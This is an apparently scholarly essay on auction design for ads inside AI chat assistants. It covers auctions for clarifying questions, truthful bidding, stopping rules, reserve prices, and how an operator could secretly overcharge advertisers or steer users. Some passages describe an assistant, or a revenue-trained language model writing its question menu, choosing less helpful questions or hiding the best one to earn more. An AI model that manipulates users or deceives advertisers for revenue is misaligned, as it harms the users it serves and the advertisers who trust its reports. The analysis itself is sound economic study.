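Each advertiser has a conversion rate of 1 for a different kind of user. Each kind of user also has a runner-up, an advertiser with a rate of 899/900. Advertiser 1 is the runner-up for two kinds of user, advertiser 2 for none, and every other advertiser for one. All other rates are zero. The assistant can ask either a question that reveals exactly which kind of user it has or one that reveals nothing.

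After the revealing question, the perfect match always wins the slot, so welfare is 1. But the winner pays 899/900 and keeps only 1/900. Each advertiser wins one time in thirty, so each bids 1/27,000 for the question, and the thirty bids add up to 1/900, or about 0.001.

After the useless question, the advertisers still bid on an average user. Advertiser 1 wins because it suits three kinds of user and no other advertiser suits more than two. The slot is worth about 0.100 to Advertiser 1 and 0.067 to the next advertiser, which leaves Advertiser 1 a profit of 0.033. It therefore bids 0.033 for the useless question, and the other 29 advertisers bid nothing.

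So the useless question wins by 0.033 to 0.001, and welfare falls to a tenth of what it could have been. Twenty-seven of the thirty kinds of user see an ad that cannot convert them. Advertiser 1 pays about a tenth of a cent for outbidding its 29 rivals. The assistant collects about 7 cents from the two auctions together. With the end-to-end auction, it would have asked the revealing question and collected almost the whole dollar.

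The usual measure of such losses is the price of anarchy, the best possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. Here it is at least 10. With 300 advertisers and a correspondingly smaller gap between the best match and the runner-up, it is at least 100, and continuing this pattern raises it without limit. Hartline (2026) writes in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that worst-case ratios came into auction theory from computer science around the turn of the century. Hartline favors them because they don't depend on the scale of the values, so the result above would be the same if each conversion were worth a thousand dollars.

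The price of anarchy is bad here even in the natural equilibrium, where every advertiser bids what the question is worth to it, so the result doesn't depend on an equilibrium that nobody would play.

Changing the payment rule for the prompt doesn't help much either. Bhawalkar and colleagues try a first-price rule, under which only the highest bidder for the winning question pays its bid, and an all-pay rule, under which every advertiser pays its bid for that question. The same thirty advertisers still have an equilibrium in which the useless question wins. Advertiser 1 bids about 0.001 for it, which matches the other 29 advertisers' combined bids for the revealing question, and the tie goes to the useless question. To change the outcome, one of the 29 would have to bid more than the 1/27,000 that the revealing question is worth to it.

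Auctions held in sequence don't always go wrong like this. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) proves that many kinds achieve at least a fixed share of the best possible welfare, a quarter in the case of all-pay auctions, if each bidder cares only about the best thing it wins across the sequence. A clarifying question doesn't meet that condition, because it isn't an item that one advertiser can win for itself, and it changes what the later ad slot is worth to every advertiser.

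### Letting the assistant calculate the bids

If advertisers find it hard to work out what a question is worth, the assistant could do it for them. Each advertiser would report only its base value. The assistant would use the base values to calculate expected profits, which it would enter as bids in the first auction, and then reuse the base values in the second. Bhawalkar and colleagues show that an advertiser may then gain by lying about its base value.

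In their example, two advertisers each value a conversion at 10. After question A, half the time only the first advertiser has any chance of a conversion, at a rate of 0.6, and half the time only the second does, at 0.8. After question B, the first advertiser's rate is always 1, and the second's is 0.4 half the time and zero otherwise. The assistant calculates these profits:

| Reports | Question A | Question B |
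|---|---|---|
| Both report 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| The second reports 20 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

When advertisers report honestly, the assistant asks question B and the second advertiser gets nothing. If the second advertiser reports 20, its calculated profit from A doubles. Its rival's calculated profit from B also shrinks, because the rival appears to face a higher price for the slot. The assistant switches to A and charges the second advertiser 3. That advertiser's true expected profit from A is 4, so it gains 1 after the payment, while advertiser welfare drops from 10 to 7.

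However, the first advertiser's conversion rate averages 0.3 under question A and 1 under question B, which the model does not allow. With two advertisers whose averages stay fixed across questions, no such lie is profitable.

With three, it can. In the shoe example with the empty question, if the trail brand reports 70 instead of 50, the calculated totals become 12 for the terrain question and 3 for the empty one, so the assistant asks about terrain. The trail brand pays nothing for the switch, since the all-terrain brand's calculated profit is now 3 either way. It therefore gains the 3 it truly expects to earn from the terrain question. This lie also happens to raise welfare from 24 to 27, but the assistant can't tell helpful exaggerations from harmful ones.

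### Prompts as their own ad unit

Perplexity came closest to selling prompts separately. Before the launch, MediaPost's *Perplexity In Talks With Brands To Change AI Search Advertising* cited a Financial Times report that brands would be able to bid on a "sponsored" question. When the format went live, the brand paid an undisclosed fee for every thousand views of the question, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Begins Testing AI Engine Sponsored Ads With Major Brands*.

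No ad auction came after the click, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this format, but the incentive looks similar. Indeed would presumably pay more for a question about Indeed than for "What kind of job are you looking for?", which would help its competitors just as much. A company that sells prompts to whoever gains most from them will tend to sell the ones that shield the buyer from competition, which aren't necessarily the ones that reveal most about the user.

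Amazon doesn't take separate bids for questions, because its prompts run on advertisers' ordinary bids. That removes the first auction's bidding problem but doesn't make the system an end-to-end auction, which would also have to account for what each prompt reveals to the other advertisers. Amazon's launch announcement, *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026), doesn't explain how the company ranks prompts.

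No one knows how much value separate auctions would waste in practice. The thirty-advertiser result requires a near tie between the top two advertisers for every kind of user. If the runner-up's conversion rate were 5% below the winner's instead of about 0.1%, bids would total 0.05 for the revealing question and 0.032 for the useless one, so the assistant would ask the revealing one.

The formula for total profits also implies a limit on how much welfare separate auctions can lose. Suppose that after the best question, the winner's profit averages at least a fifth of the value created. Any question that beats it in the first auction must bring at least as much profit, and welfare can't be lower than profit, so separate auctions achieve at least a fifth of the best possible welfare. The winner's share of the value is likely to be smallest in popular searches with many similar advertisers,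 so separate auctions are riskiest there.

The closest measurement comes from a different setting, the two-stage process many ad systems use. They shortlist ads with a quick, rough estimate of click rates, then auction the shortlisted ads using a better estimate. Wang and colleagues found that choosing the shortlist with the later auction in mind raised welfare by 4.35% and revenue by 4.59% on industrial data. Advertisers submit a single bid in both versions, so these gains reflect better shortlisting and are not evidence of how firms would bid for questions.

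Shortlisting can also save time without requiring two auctions. *LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chatbot ad auction in which a quick text comparison picks a few candidates and a language model then scores how well each one fits the conversation. Each advertiser submits one bid, which counts at both stages. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have gotten it both onto the shortlist and into first place. Under the paper's assumptions, honest bidding remains each advertiser's best strategy. LERA chooses only an ad, so a version for prompts would still have to compare the questions.

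## Does truthful bidding stop the assistant from choosing questions for its own gain?

When the trail and road brands are the only bidders, the end-to-end auction selects the question about terrain. That question creates the most advertiser welfare but earns the assistant nothing. The assistant would earn more from the targeted question, and even more from asking no question. Truthful bidding doesn't remove this incentive, because advertisers can bid only on the questions the assistant offers them.

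### What each question earns the assistant

Bhawalkar and colleagues don't compare the shoe questions by revenue, so the revenue figures below are new calculations from their numbers. With two advertisers, the first-stage externality is zero, so revenue is just the expected second price. After the terrain question, the losing brand's effective value is always zero, so the winner pays nothing. After the targeted question, the trail brand pays nothing if the user clicks. If the user doesn't click, which happens three times in four, the road brand pays 5, so expected revenue is 3.75. If the assistant asks nothing, the trail brand wins by 15 to 9 and pays 9.

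| Question | Advertiser welfare | Assistant's revenue | Sum | Conversions per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 24 | 0 | 24 | 60 |
| Targeted | 20.25 | 3.75 | 24 | 52.5 |
| None | 15 | 9 | 24 | 30 |

The last column roughly measures the user's interest, if a conversion is a sale and the buyers like their shoes. After the terrain question, every user sees an ad for shoes that suit the surface they run on. With no question, everyone sees the trail brand's ad, including the half who run on roads and never buy from it. So the assistant earns the most from the choice that shows the most people the wrong shoes. It also earns 9 if it asks "Would you like to see more shoes?", which reveals nothing about terrain.

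The sums in the table are equal for a simple reason. After any response, welfare is the higher of the two effective values and the price is the lower one, so together they make up the total of both. Let $W(\ell)$ be the expected welfare from question $\ell$ and $P(\ell)$ the expected price. Averaging over the responses gives

$$W(\ell) + P(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell}\big[v_1\alpha_1(\ell,\sigma) + v_2\alpha_2(\ell,\sigma)\big] = v_1\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha_1(\theta)] + v_2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha_2(\theta)]$$

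The right-hand side doesn't contain $\ell$, because a question can't change an advertiser's average conversion rate in this model. For the two shoe brands, the right-hand side is 15 plus 9. So every dollar of value that a question creates costs the assistant a dollar. The advertisers gain two dollars, the one the question created and the one the assistant lost.

It follows that with two advertisers, the assistant never earns more by asking a question than by not asking. Asking can't lower expected welfare, since the assistant could always ignore the answer, so it can't raise revenue. This holds whatever the advertisers bid and however good the question is.

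A question that changes what users want is an exception, because it can raise an advertiser's average rate. The version of the targeted question that turned users away from the road brand would earn the assistant 9 instead of 3.75. In the two-advertiser model, the assistant earns less when it finds out what users want, but not when it persuades them.

### When a good question pays the assistant too

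The result depends on having only two advertisers. Suppose instead that four compete, two for each terrain. The trail brands value a conversion at 40 and 36, and the road brands value one at 30 and 20. Each brand converts every user on its own terrain and nobody on the other. Users are split equally between the two terrains.

| Advertiser | No question | User runs on trails | User runs on roads |
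|---|---|---|---|
| Trail brand A | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Trail brand B | 18 | 36 | 0 |
| Road brand C | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Road brand D | 10 | 0 | 20 |

If the assistant asks nothing, brand A wins and pays 18, and welfare is 20. If it asks about terrain, brand A pays 36 for a trail runner and brand C pays 20 for a road runner. Revenue rises to 28 (half of 36 plus half of 20) and welfare to 35 (half of 40 plus half of 30). The payments include no first-stage externality, because the terrain question would still be best if any single advertiser dropped out. In this example, the same question is best for the assistant, the advertisers and the runners. These calculations are also new.

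In the two-brand market, the user's answer eliminates the winner's only rival, but here it leaves the winner with a rival that wants the same user and can pay almost as much. The revealing question in the thirty-advertiser example also leaves every winner with a close rival.

But this agreement lasts only while more than two advertisers have a chance of making the sale. Once this user turns out to run on trails, only brands A and B still have a chance, and the two-advertiser result applies again. In a more realistic version, where some trail runners buy from neither brand, a further question about foot width might show which of the two fits this runner better. The runner would surely like to know, but the assistant would lose a dollar for every dollar of value the answer created.

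The assistant's incentive also depends on what the question is about. Suppose it asks users in the two-brand market whether they plan to buy this week. Half say yes, which doubles both brands' conversion rates, and the other half are not buying. The effective values become 30 and 18 for the first group and zero for the second. Welfare stays at 15 and revenue at 9, because the same brand has the higher effective value whenever a sale is possible. An assistant that cares about revenue therefore has a reason to avoid the question about terrain but not this one.

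### Leaving a question off the menu

The model of Bhawalkar and colleagues takes the list of possible questions as given, but in practice someone at the company or a language model has to write it. Let $M$ be the menu of questions the auction may choose from, which can include silence. If the assistant fixes $M$ before the bids arrive, the earlier proof that honest bids are best still holds, with the plans limited to questions in $M$. The term subtracted from advertiser $i$'s gain becomes $\max_{\ell \in M} SW_{-i}(\ell)$, which still doesn't depend on $i$'s own bid. The proof doesn't depend on how good the menu is, so VCG is truthful whether the menu has fifty questions or one.

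So the assistant can drop the terrain question from the two-brand market and earn 3.75 instead of nothing, while every advertiser still bids truthfully. If it also drops the targeted question, it earns 9.

With a third bidder, the menu can have less obvious effects. Suppose an all-terrain brand joins and again values a conversion at 40. This time it converts 80% of users, except for experienced trail runners, who never buy from it. Experienced trail runners make up half of all trail runners, and they are the only users who click the targeted question. The brand's effective value is 16 if the user clicks the terrain question and 32 if the user doesn't. Its other effective values are the same as in the earlier example.

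| Menu | Question asked | Advertiser welfare | Assistant's revenue | Conversions per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain, targeted, none | Targeted | 35.25 | 12.75 | 82.5 |
| Targeted, none | Targeted | 35.25 | 9 | 82.5 |
| Terrain, none | Terrain | 31 | 17 | 70 |
| None | None | 24 | 15 | 60 |

The assistant now earns the most from the menu that leaves out the targeted question. This menu raises revenue from 12.75 to 17, but the number of users who find something to buy falls from 82.5 in 100 to 70. Asking nothing would earn 15, so the assistant still has an incentive to ask a question, but not the one that would help the most users.

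The first two rows differ only in whether the menu includes the terrain question, which the assistant never asks. Including it raises the all-terrain brand's payment by 3.75, because the brand has to pay for having kept the assistant from asking it. A company can therefore raise its revenue by adding questions to the menu as well as by removing them, and the bidders bid truthfully in both cases.

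This can happen without anyone planning it. A product team that tests several menus and keeps the one that earns the most would end up with the third row without considering runners at all. The same could happen if a language model writes the candidate questions and its training rewards revenue.

The proof requires that bids not influence the menu. If an advertiser's bid can change which questions are available, the advertiser gains some control over the subtracted term. The same problem arises if a company uses last month's bids to set this month's menu, since an advertiser might bid low for a while to get a better menu later.

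### Stopping the conversation early

An assistant that can't change the menu may still decide when to stop asking questions. Banchio and colleagues study this decision in a model with one ad slot and two advertisers. Each ad is a good match for the user with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the user clicks on an ad exactly when it is a good match. Each advertiser's value for a click is private.

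The assistant announces either a second-price auction or a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. It collects bids before the conversation begins. As the user talks, the assistant's estimates of the two match probabilities change, and they would become certain if the conversation went on forever. The assistant can stop at any time, run the announced auction on its current estimates and show the winner's ad. The winner pays only if the user clicks. Advertisers can't revise their bids during the conversation, since they could hardly follow every one. Because the assistant has committed to an auction format but not to a stopping time, it stops when that earns it the most.

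In a second-price auction, the assistant stops asking questions immediately. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the current match probabilities and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the bids. If the assistant stops now, it expects to earn the smaller of $\mu_1 b_1$ and $\mu_2 b_2$. Neither amount changes on average as the conversation goes on, and the smaller of two uncertain amounts can't average more than either of them does, so waiting can't raise expected revenue. This holds for every pair of bids, so bids don't affect the timing and honest bidding remains best. The argument extends the two-brand result from a single question to a whole conversation.

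Suppose two ads compete, half of all ads are good matches, and values per click are spread evenly between zero and one dollar. The lower of the two values is, on average, a third of a dollar. An assistant that runs the auction immediately collects that amount whenever the winning ad is a good match, which is half the time, so it earns about 17 cents on average. If it waited until it was certain which ads were good matches, the winner would pay something only if both were. That happens a quarter of the time, so revenue would drop to about 8 cents. Waiting would be better for the user, however, because it would raise the chance of seeing a relevant ad from a half to three quarters.

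In a first-price auction, the assistant earns the larger of $\mu_1 b_1$ and $\mu_2 b_2$, which can only grow on average. It therefore keeps learning until the end and shows the best match. But the advertisers see this coming. An advertiser pays only if its own ad is a good match, and in that case there is still a chance of $1-p$ that its rival has dropped out, so it has less reason to bid high. With $F$ for the distribution of values and $f$ for its density, an advertiser with value $v$ bids

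$$\beta(v) = \frac{1}{\frac{1-p}{p} + F(v)} \int_0^v y\,f(y)\,dy$$

In the example, an advertiser that values a click at one dollar bids 25 cents, but would bid 50 cents if both ads were sure to be good matches. The low bids cancel out the benefit of better matching, and the assistant again earns about 8 cents.

This is no coincidence. Two auctions that always pick the same winner earn the same on average under standard conditions, a result known as revenue equivalence. The first-price auction therefore earns what a second-price auction would earn at the end of the conversation, when both ads have to be good matches, which has probability $p^2$. The second-price auction run at the start needs only the winner's ad to be a good match, which has probability $p$. So

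$$\frac{\text{second-price revenue}}{\text{first-price revenue}} = \frac{1}{p}$$

for any distribution of values that meets the paper's regularity condition. If one ad in ten is a good match, the second-price auction earns ten times as much.

Users may also leave before the assistant has finished learning. The second-price assistant still stops immediately. The first-price assistant stops earlier than before, especially if one bid is much higher than the other, because it then has more to lose by waiting. Banchio and colleagues show that the second-price auction still earns more than the first-price auction if users leave slowly enough.

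With more than two advertisers, the second-price assistant sometimes has a reason to continue. Banchio and colleagues analyse a case in which the assistant can learn only that an ad is a bad match. With three advertisers, it continues if the second-highest bid is less than twice the third, and stops at once if it is more than twice the third. Continuing risks losing a rival bidder, which is worthwhile only if the third advertiser can replace it with a reasonably high bid. Once a bad match has been ruled out and two advertisers remain, the assistant stops, so it never continues longer than a first-price assistant would.

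This rule can reward dishonest bidding, as a small example that isn't in the paper shows. Three advertisers value a click at 10, 9 and 4. If they bid honestly, the assistant stops immediately because 9 is more than twice 4, so the first advertiser wins and the second gets nothing. If the second bids 7 instead, the assistant continues. If the first advertiser's ad then turns out to be a bad match, the second wins and pays 4 for a click worth 9 to it. With three advertisers, bids can influence the assistant's decision to stop. They couldn't with two, which is the only reason second-price bidding was honest in that case.

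### Reserve prices

The assistant loses money on a good question when the answer leaves the winner without competition. Sellers usually protect against weak competition with a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. Suppose the assistant charges the shoe brands at least 25 for each conversion. After the terrain question, whichever brand wins has a conversion rate of 0.6 and pays 15. The targeted question now earns 13.13. Silence still earns 9, because the road brand's competition already pushes the price above the reserve. The most useful question is now also the most profitable.

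A low reserve isn't enough for this. The terrain question earns 0.6 times the reserve, so it beats silence only if the reserve is above 15, half the road brand's bid. Banchio and colleagues find the same threshold for conversations. Let $R$ be the reserve, $b_2$ the lower bid and $\mu$ the current chance that each ad is a good match. Stopping now earns $\mu b_2$. An assistant that waits until it is certain collects $b_2$ if both ads are good matches and $R$ if only one is, which comes to

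$$\mu^2 b_2 + 2\mu(1-\mu)R$$

This is more than $\mu b_2$ exactly when $b_2$ is less than $2R$. If both bids are above $2R$, the assistant stops at once, as it would without a reserve.

Bids now affect the timing, so an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding below its true value. Banchio and colleagues gave a simple version of this argument in a 2024 talk. In their example, an advertiser's value is slightly above $2R$. If its rival also bids above $2R$, an honest bid makes the assistant stop, and the advertiser either loses or wins with almost no profit. If it instead bids slightly below $2R$, the assistant waits. The rival may then drop out, which would let the advertiser pay $R$ for something it values at about $2R$.

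The road brand can do the same. Suppose the reserve is 14, and the assistant chooses the question that earns the most after it has seen the bids. If the road brand bids its true value of 30, the assistant earns 9 by staying silent and 8.40 by asking about terrain, so it stays silent and the road brand wins no users. If the road brand bids 27, the assistant earns only 8.10 by staying silent, so it asks about terrain. The road brand then wins the road runners at the reserve price and expects a profit of 4.80. Its untruthful bid also doubles the number of users who find shoes to buy.

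Banchio and colleagues prove that for some distributions of values, no second-price auction with a reserve earns as much as the best possible auction. This happens only when the distribution includes values above twice the best reserve. It doesn't happen when values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, because the best reserve is then half the maximum. A first-price auction with the right reserve always earns as much as the best possible auction. The reserve limits how far advertisers can lower their bids, and the assistant still has an incentive to learn as much as it can, so it needs no promise about timing. With reserves, the first-price auction therefore becomes the more profitable format, even though it isn't truthful.

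An auction can have a reserve price and still be truthful. It stops being truthful when the assistant can choose the question or the timing after seeing the bids. *Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026) proposes an auction for chatbot ads that raises or lowers the price an advertiser must beat based on its rivals' bids. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy even if the assistant's estimates of advertisers' values are wrong, because the pricing rule is fixed and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. With language-model agents as bidders, the auction earned 6.2% more than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve.

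Sheng and Guo take the conversation as given, so their assistant doesn't choose any questions. They also assume that advertisers' values rise and fall together, as they do when a user turns out to be ready to buy. They exclude close substitutes whose values move in opposite directions, as they do when a user answers the terrain question.

### Why auctioneers hold back information

Economists studied this conflict long before advertisers could pay for a chatbot's questions. In *Ignorance Promotes Competition*, Ganuza (2003) asks how much an auctioneer should tell bidders about an object when their tastes differ. The paper opens with a line from Oscar Wilde about a hostess who treats her guests as an auctioneer treats his goods. She either explains them away or "tells one everything about them except what one wants to know".

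Ganuza's simplest example has two possible values, say 40 for a bidder who likes the object and 20 for one who doesn't, each equally likely. If the auctioneer reveals nothing, everyone bids the average of 30, and the price is 30. If it reveals everything, the price is 40 when at least two bidders like the object and 20 otherwise. With two bidders, both like it a quarter of the time, so the expected price is 25. With three bidders it is 30, the same as when the auctioneer reveals nothing, and with four it is 33.75. When bidders have more information, the object goes to someone who wants it, but that person also keeps more of the value. As the number of bidders grows, the winner keeps less, so the auctioneer reveals more.

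This differs from the older and better-known linkage principle of Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, under which auctioneers should reveal everything they know. As Ganuza explains, Milgrom and Weber study information that moves all bidders' values in the same direction. For example, learning that a used car has a sound engine raises its value to every potential buyer. But news that a runner prefers trails is good for one shoe brand and bad for another, so it can change who wins. Board (2009), in *Revealing information in auctions*, calls this the allocation effect.

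Online advertisers ran into the problem when targeting became more precise. *Online Advertising* (Levin and Milgrom, 2009) uses the term conflation for treating similar but different goods as one product. Grain traders did this in the nineteenth century when they sorted wheat into grades instead of haggling over samples. Conflation matches buyers to goods somewhat less precisely, but more buyers bid for the same product.

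Levin and Milgrom cite a Forbes report that Facebook suggested prices of 3 to 13 cents a click for an ad aimed at Harvard economics majors, and 54 to 71 cents for one aimed at all Harvard graduates. The two audiences differ in more than size, so the comparison is only anecdotal, but Levin and Milgrom think it suggests that few advertisers were after the economics majors in particular. A clarifying question also divides a broad audience into narrow ones, and advertisers may not be competing for the narrow ones.

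Levin and Milgrom agree that irrelevant ads are annoying and wasteful, and they don't conclude that publishers should avoid targeting. They weigh better matches against two drawbacks: narrow audiences can bring low prices, and well-informed advertisers may pick out the best users and leave the rest to others. An assistant's question avoids part of the second drawback, at least in the model of Bhawalkar and colleagues, where every advertiser learns the answer. The risk of low prices remains, and it falls on the party that chooses the question.

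*Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) works out how much a seller would reveal if it could choose freely. The setting is a second-price auction in which bidders start out knowing nothing about their own values. The seller earns the most by telling bidders with low values exactly what the object is worth to them, and telling bidders with high values only that their values are above some threshold. Bidders above the threshold all bid the same amount, so if there are at least two of them, the winner pays everything it expects the object to be worth.

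The share of values above the threshold depends only on the number of bidders. With two bidders, all values are above it, so the seller reveals nothing, as Board had already found. With three, the top 75% are above it. The share shrinks towards zero as more bidders join, but the expected number of bidders above the threshold stays close to two. That fits the conversation model, where the assistant stops once only two advertisers are left. The bidders would prefer nearly the opposite policy, which hides differences among low values and reveals the high ones, so that a bidder with an unusually good match can win at a low price.

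An assistant can't follow this policy exactly. Bergemann and colleagues let the seller inform each bidder separately about its own value, whereas a user's click is one signal that shifts every advertiser's value at once. The available questions also may not divide users at the right point. The paper's result still suggests that the assistant's interests and the user's are furthest apart when few firms can meet the user's need. If only two can, the assistant earns the most by asking nothing. For running shoes in general, with dozens of sellers for every surface, it may earn the most by asking nearly everything that would help.

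## Could anyone tell if the assistant broke the auction's rules?

Suppose the assistant announces the end-to-end auction and promises to ask whichever question creates the most advertiser welfare, even when another question would earn the assistant more. Each advertiser learns which question the user saw, whether its own ad ran and what it owes, but not what anyone else bid. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) analyze how far an auctioneer in this position can depart from its announced rules without bidders detecting it.

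### An invented second bid

In the earlier example with one ad slot, A, B and C honestly bid $10, $7 and $4, so A should pay $7 in a second-price auction. But the assistant could tell A that the second-highest bid was $9.50 and charge that instead. B and C would know only that they lost. A would see that it won and paid less than its bid, just as it would if a rival had really bid $9.50.

Akbarpour and Li call this an innocent explanation: some set of rival bids under which an honest auctioneer would have treated A in exactly the same way. A departure from the rules is safe if every bidder's experience has an innocent explanation, though the explanations needn't agree with each other. An auction is credible if no safe departure earns the auctioneer more, on average, than following the rules. The second-price auction fails this test. (A bill of 11 would not be safe, because no rival bid could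 make A win at that price.)

This also happens in practice. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. They also quote a 2017 trade newsletter reporting that some online ad auctioneers raised their price floors after the bids came in. Publishers and ad buyers each held only part of the data, so neither could detect this without sharing what they had.

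In a first-price auction, A pays its own bid and can check the bill without knowing anything about B or C, but the format isn't truthful. An ascending auction, where the price climbs until only one bidder is left, is truthful because A does best to stay in until the price reaches 10. The assistant could still invent a rival to keep the price climbing after B drops out at 7. But it doesn't know where A will stop, and if A quits, the assistant loses its only buyer. With the right reserve price, that risk is enough to keep the auctioneer honest. However, an ascending auction takes many rounds, and some internet ad auctions have to finish within milliseconds.

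Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximizes revenue can have any two of three properties, but not all three. It can be sealed, truthful or credible. Sealed means that each bidder acts once, without seeing what the others have done. The proof covers auctions of a single item in which only the winner pays and bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution.

The end-to-end auction maximizes advertiser welfare rather than revenue, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the reasoning behind it does. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, a bidder's payment has to depend on the other bids. In a sealed auction, the operator knows those bids and the bidder doesn't, so the operator can invent bids that justify the highest charge.

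### What an advertiser can't see

In the model of Bhawalkar and colleagues, everything except the bids is public, which is enough to rule out some cheating. In the market with only a trail brand and a road brand, the assistant would earn more by asking the targeted question than the terrain question. But the trail brand could work out that the terrain question creates more welfare whatever the road brand bids, so it would know the assistant had broken its promise if it asked the targeted one.

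A real advertiser couldn't tell whether the assistant broke the auction's rules. The conversion rates and response probabilities are estimates inside the company's prediction models. The candidate questions may exist only for the second it takes a language model to write them and the system to discard all but one. An advertiser sees the wording that the user saw but can't tell whether the system also generated a more neutral version.

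The payment formula makes the hidden information valuable. An advertiser pays the most its rivals could have gained if it had not taken part, minus what they gain from the question the assistant asked. The first amount usually depends on a question that no user saw, and every dollar by which the assistant overstates it adds a dollar to the advertiser's bill.

In the three-brand market, the all-terrain brand bids 40 and converts 80% of users, except for experienced trail runners, who never buy from it. The assistant asks the targeted question, which only those runners click, and they make up a quarter of users. The all-terrain brand wins the slot for everyone else at an effective value of 32, so the outcome is worth 24 to it on average. It owes 12.75, which is the 24 that the others could have had from the terrain question minus the 11.25 they now get. If the assistant pretends that the road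 brand bid 40 instead of 30, the terrain question appears to be worth 3 dollars more to the others, and the bill rises to 15.75. If the pretended bid is 67.50, the terrain question appears to be worth 35.25 to the others, and the bill rises to 24, the full value of the outcome to the all-terrain brand. The assistant can't pretend that the bid was any higher, because then it should have asked the terrain question instead.

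The assistant can also raise the bill without inventing a bid. If it claims that the road brand converts 80% rather than 60% of users who ignore the terrain question, the bill also rises by 3 dollars. No click data can refute the claim, since nobody in this conversation saw that question. An auditor with all the estimates might notice that the road brand's average conversion rate now differs between questions, which can't happen under the model. In a market with more brands, the assistant could exaggerate how well a question separates users without changing the averages.

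### A different question, with an alibi for everyone

An assistant that steers users will break the auction's rules in its choice of question as well as in its prices. Suppose that, in the same three-brand market, it asks about terrain when it should have asked the targeted question, then charges the ordinary second price for the slot. Even if the menu and all the rates are public, what each brand sees is consistent with an assistant that followed the rules.

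| Brand | What it sees after the terrain question | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trail | Wins if the user clicks, and pays 16 | The road brand bid more than 67.50 |
| All-terrain | Wins if the user doesn't click, and pays 18 | The trail brand bid more than 107 |
| Road | Never wins and pays nothing | The trail brand bid more than 107 |

The explanations contradict each other, since the trail brand knows that it bid 50. But the brands are competitors and have little reason to compare bids. Under the rules, only the all-terrain brand would pay, because the trail brand's rivals expect 24 with or without it. The switch raises the assistant's expected revenue from 12.75 to 17 and lowers the number of users who find shoes to buy from 82.5 in 100 to 70, just as leaving the targeted question off the menu would. (These figures apply Akbarpour and Li's test to an extended version of Bhawalkar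 and colleagues' example, and neither paper contains them.)

An assistant that also cheats on prices can profit more from asking the better question. If it charges every winner its full reported value, it collects all of the advertiser welfare, which is 35.25 with the targeted question (a quarter of 45 plus three quarters of 32) and 31 with the terrain question (half of 30 plus half of 32). The targeted question becomes more profitable once the assistant takes more than half of what the winners would otherwise have kept. This only works while the brands bid honestly, and brands that expect to pay their full bid will lower it.

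If an assistant's announced rules don't cover how it writes the menu of clarifying questions, it can steer users without breaking them. For example, it could leave the best question off the menu or pick the wording that sells more shoes.

### How often people cheat when they can

In Akbarpour and Li's theory, an auctioneer cheats whenever it is safe and profitable. Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested this with 357 participants at the University of East Anglia. In each round, two buyers drew private values between 0 and 100 tokens and bid for an imaginary item. A third participant was the seller and kept the revenue. Everyone kept the same role for ten rounds but had new anonymous partners each time, so sellers couldn't build a reputation.

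In two of the treatments, the seller had no decisions to make and the experimenters' software applied the rules. In the third, the instructions described a second-price auction, but the seller saw both bids and could pick either buyer as the winner and charge any price up to that buyer's bid. Only the seller and the winner learned the price.

| Treatment | Typical bid, as a share of value | Average price |
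|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 74% | 50 |
| Second-price auction, rules enforced | 101% | 36 |
| Second-price auction, seller decides | 83% | 53 |

Of the 48 sellers who could cheat, 23 did so in every round, 22 did sometimes and 3 never did. Those who cheated did it by overcharging, and they almost always gave the item to the higher bidder. They were more likely to overcharge when the gap between the bids was larger.

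But most sellers cheated less than they could have. On average, they took 60% of the gap between the two bids, and only six took all of it every time. Buyers seem to have expected about this much cheating, since they bid less than in the enforced second-price auction and more than in the first-price auction. The theory had predicted that they would bid as they would in a first-price auction.

Dianat and Freer suspected that the sellers disliked breaking rules, so they ran a fourth treatment in which sellers had the same powers but the instructions no longer mentioned any rule about the price. Sellers then took another 27 percentage points of the gap, and buyers lowered their bids to 75% of their values, about the same as in the first-price auction.

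It is unclear how much of this restraint would carry over to a company. The sellers in the laboratory set each price by hand and knew which rule they were breaking. In an ad system, software sets the prices, and engineers may adopt a change because it raised revenue in a test, without thinking of it as cheating. But a company also has a reputation to lose, a factor the experiment deliberately left out.

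### Shills, private costs and platforms without rules

An auctioneer can also cheat by submitting disguised bids in its own auction to push up the price. In *Shill-Proof Auctions*, Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) study these shill bids and cite an estimate that nearly 10% of all bidders on eBay Motors are shills. They call an auction strongly shill-proof if the auctioneer can't profit from shilling even when it knows every bidder's value, and weakly shill-proof if shilling isn't profitable on average.

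The Dutch auction with the right reserve price is the only revenue-maximizing auction with public bidding that is strongly shill-proof. The price falls until somebody claims the item, so a shill bid ends the auction at once and leaves the item unsold. But the Dutch auction isn't truthful. Komo and colleagues also find that no revenue-maximizing auction in which each bidder acts only once is both truthful and even weakly shill-proof, a trilemma much like Akbarpour and Li's.

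Shilling is less risky in the end-to-end auction than on eBay, where a shill sometimes wins by accident. In the three-brand market, a fake road brand bidding 67 would raise the all-terrain brand's payment to almost 24 without ever winning the slot. The assistant would still ask the targeted question, because it would be worth 35.25 and the terrain question only 35.10. If the user didn't click, the fake brand's effective value of 26.80 would lose to the all-terrain brand's 32.

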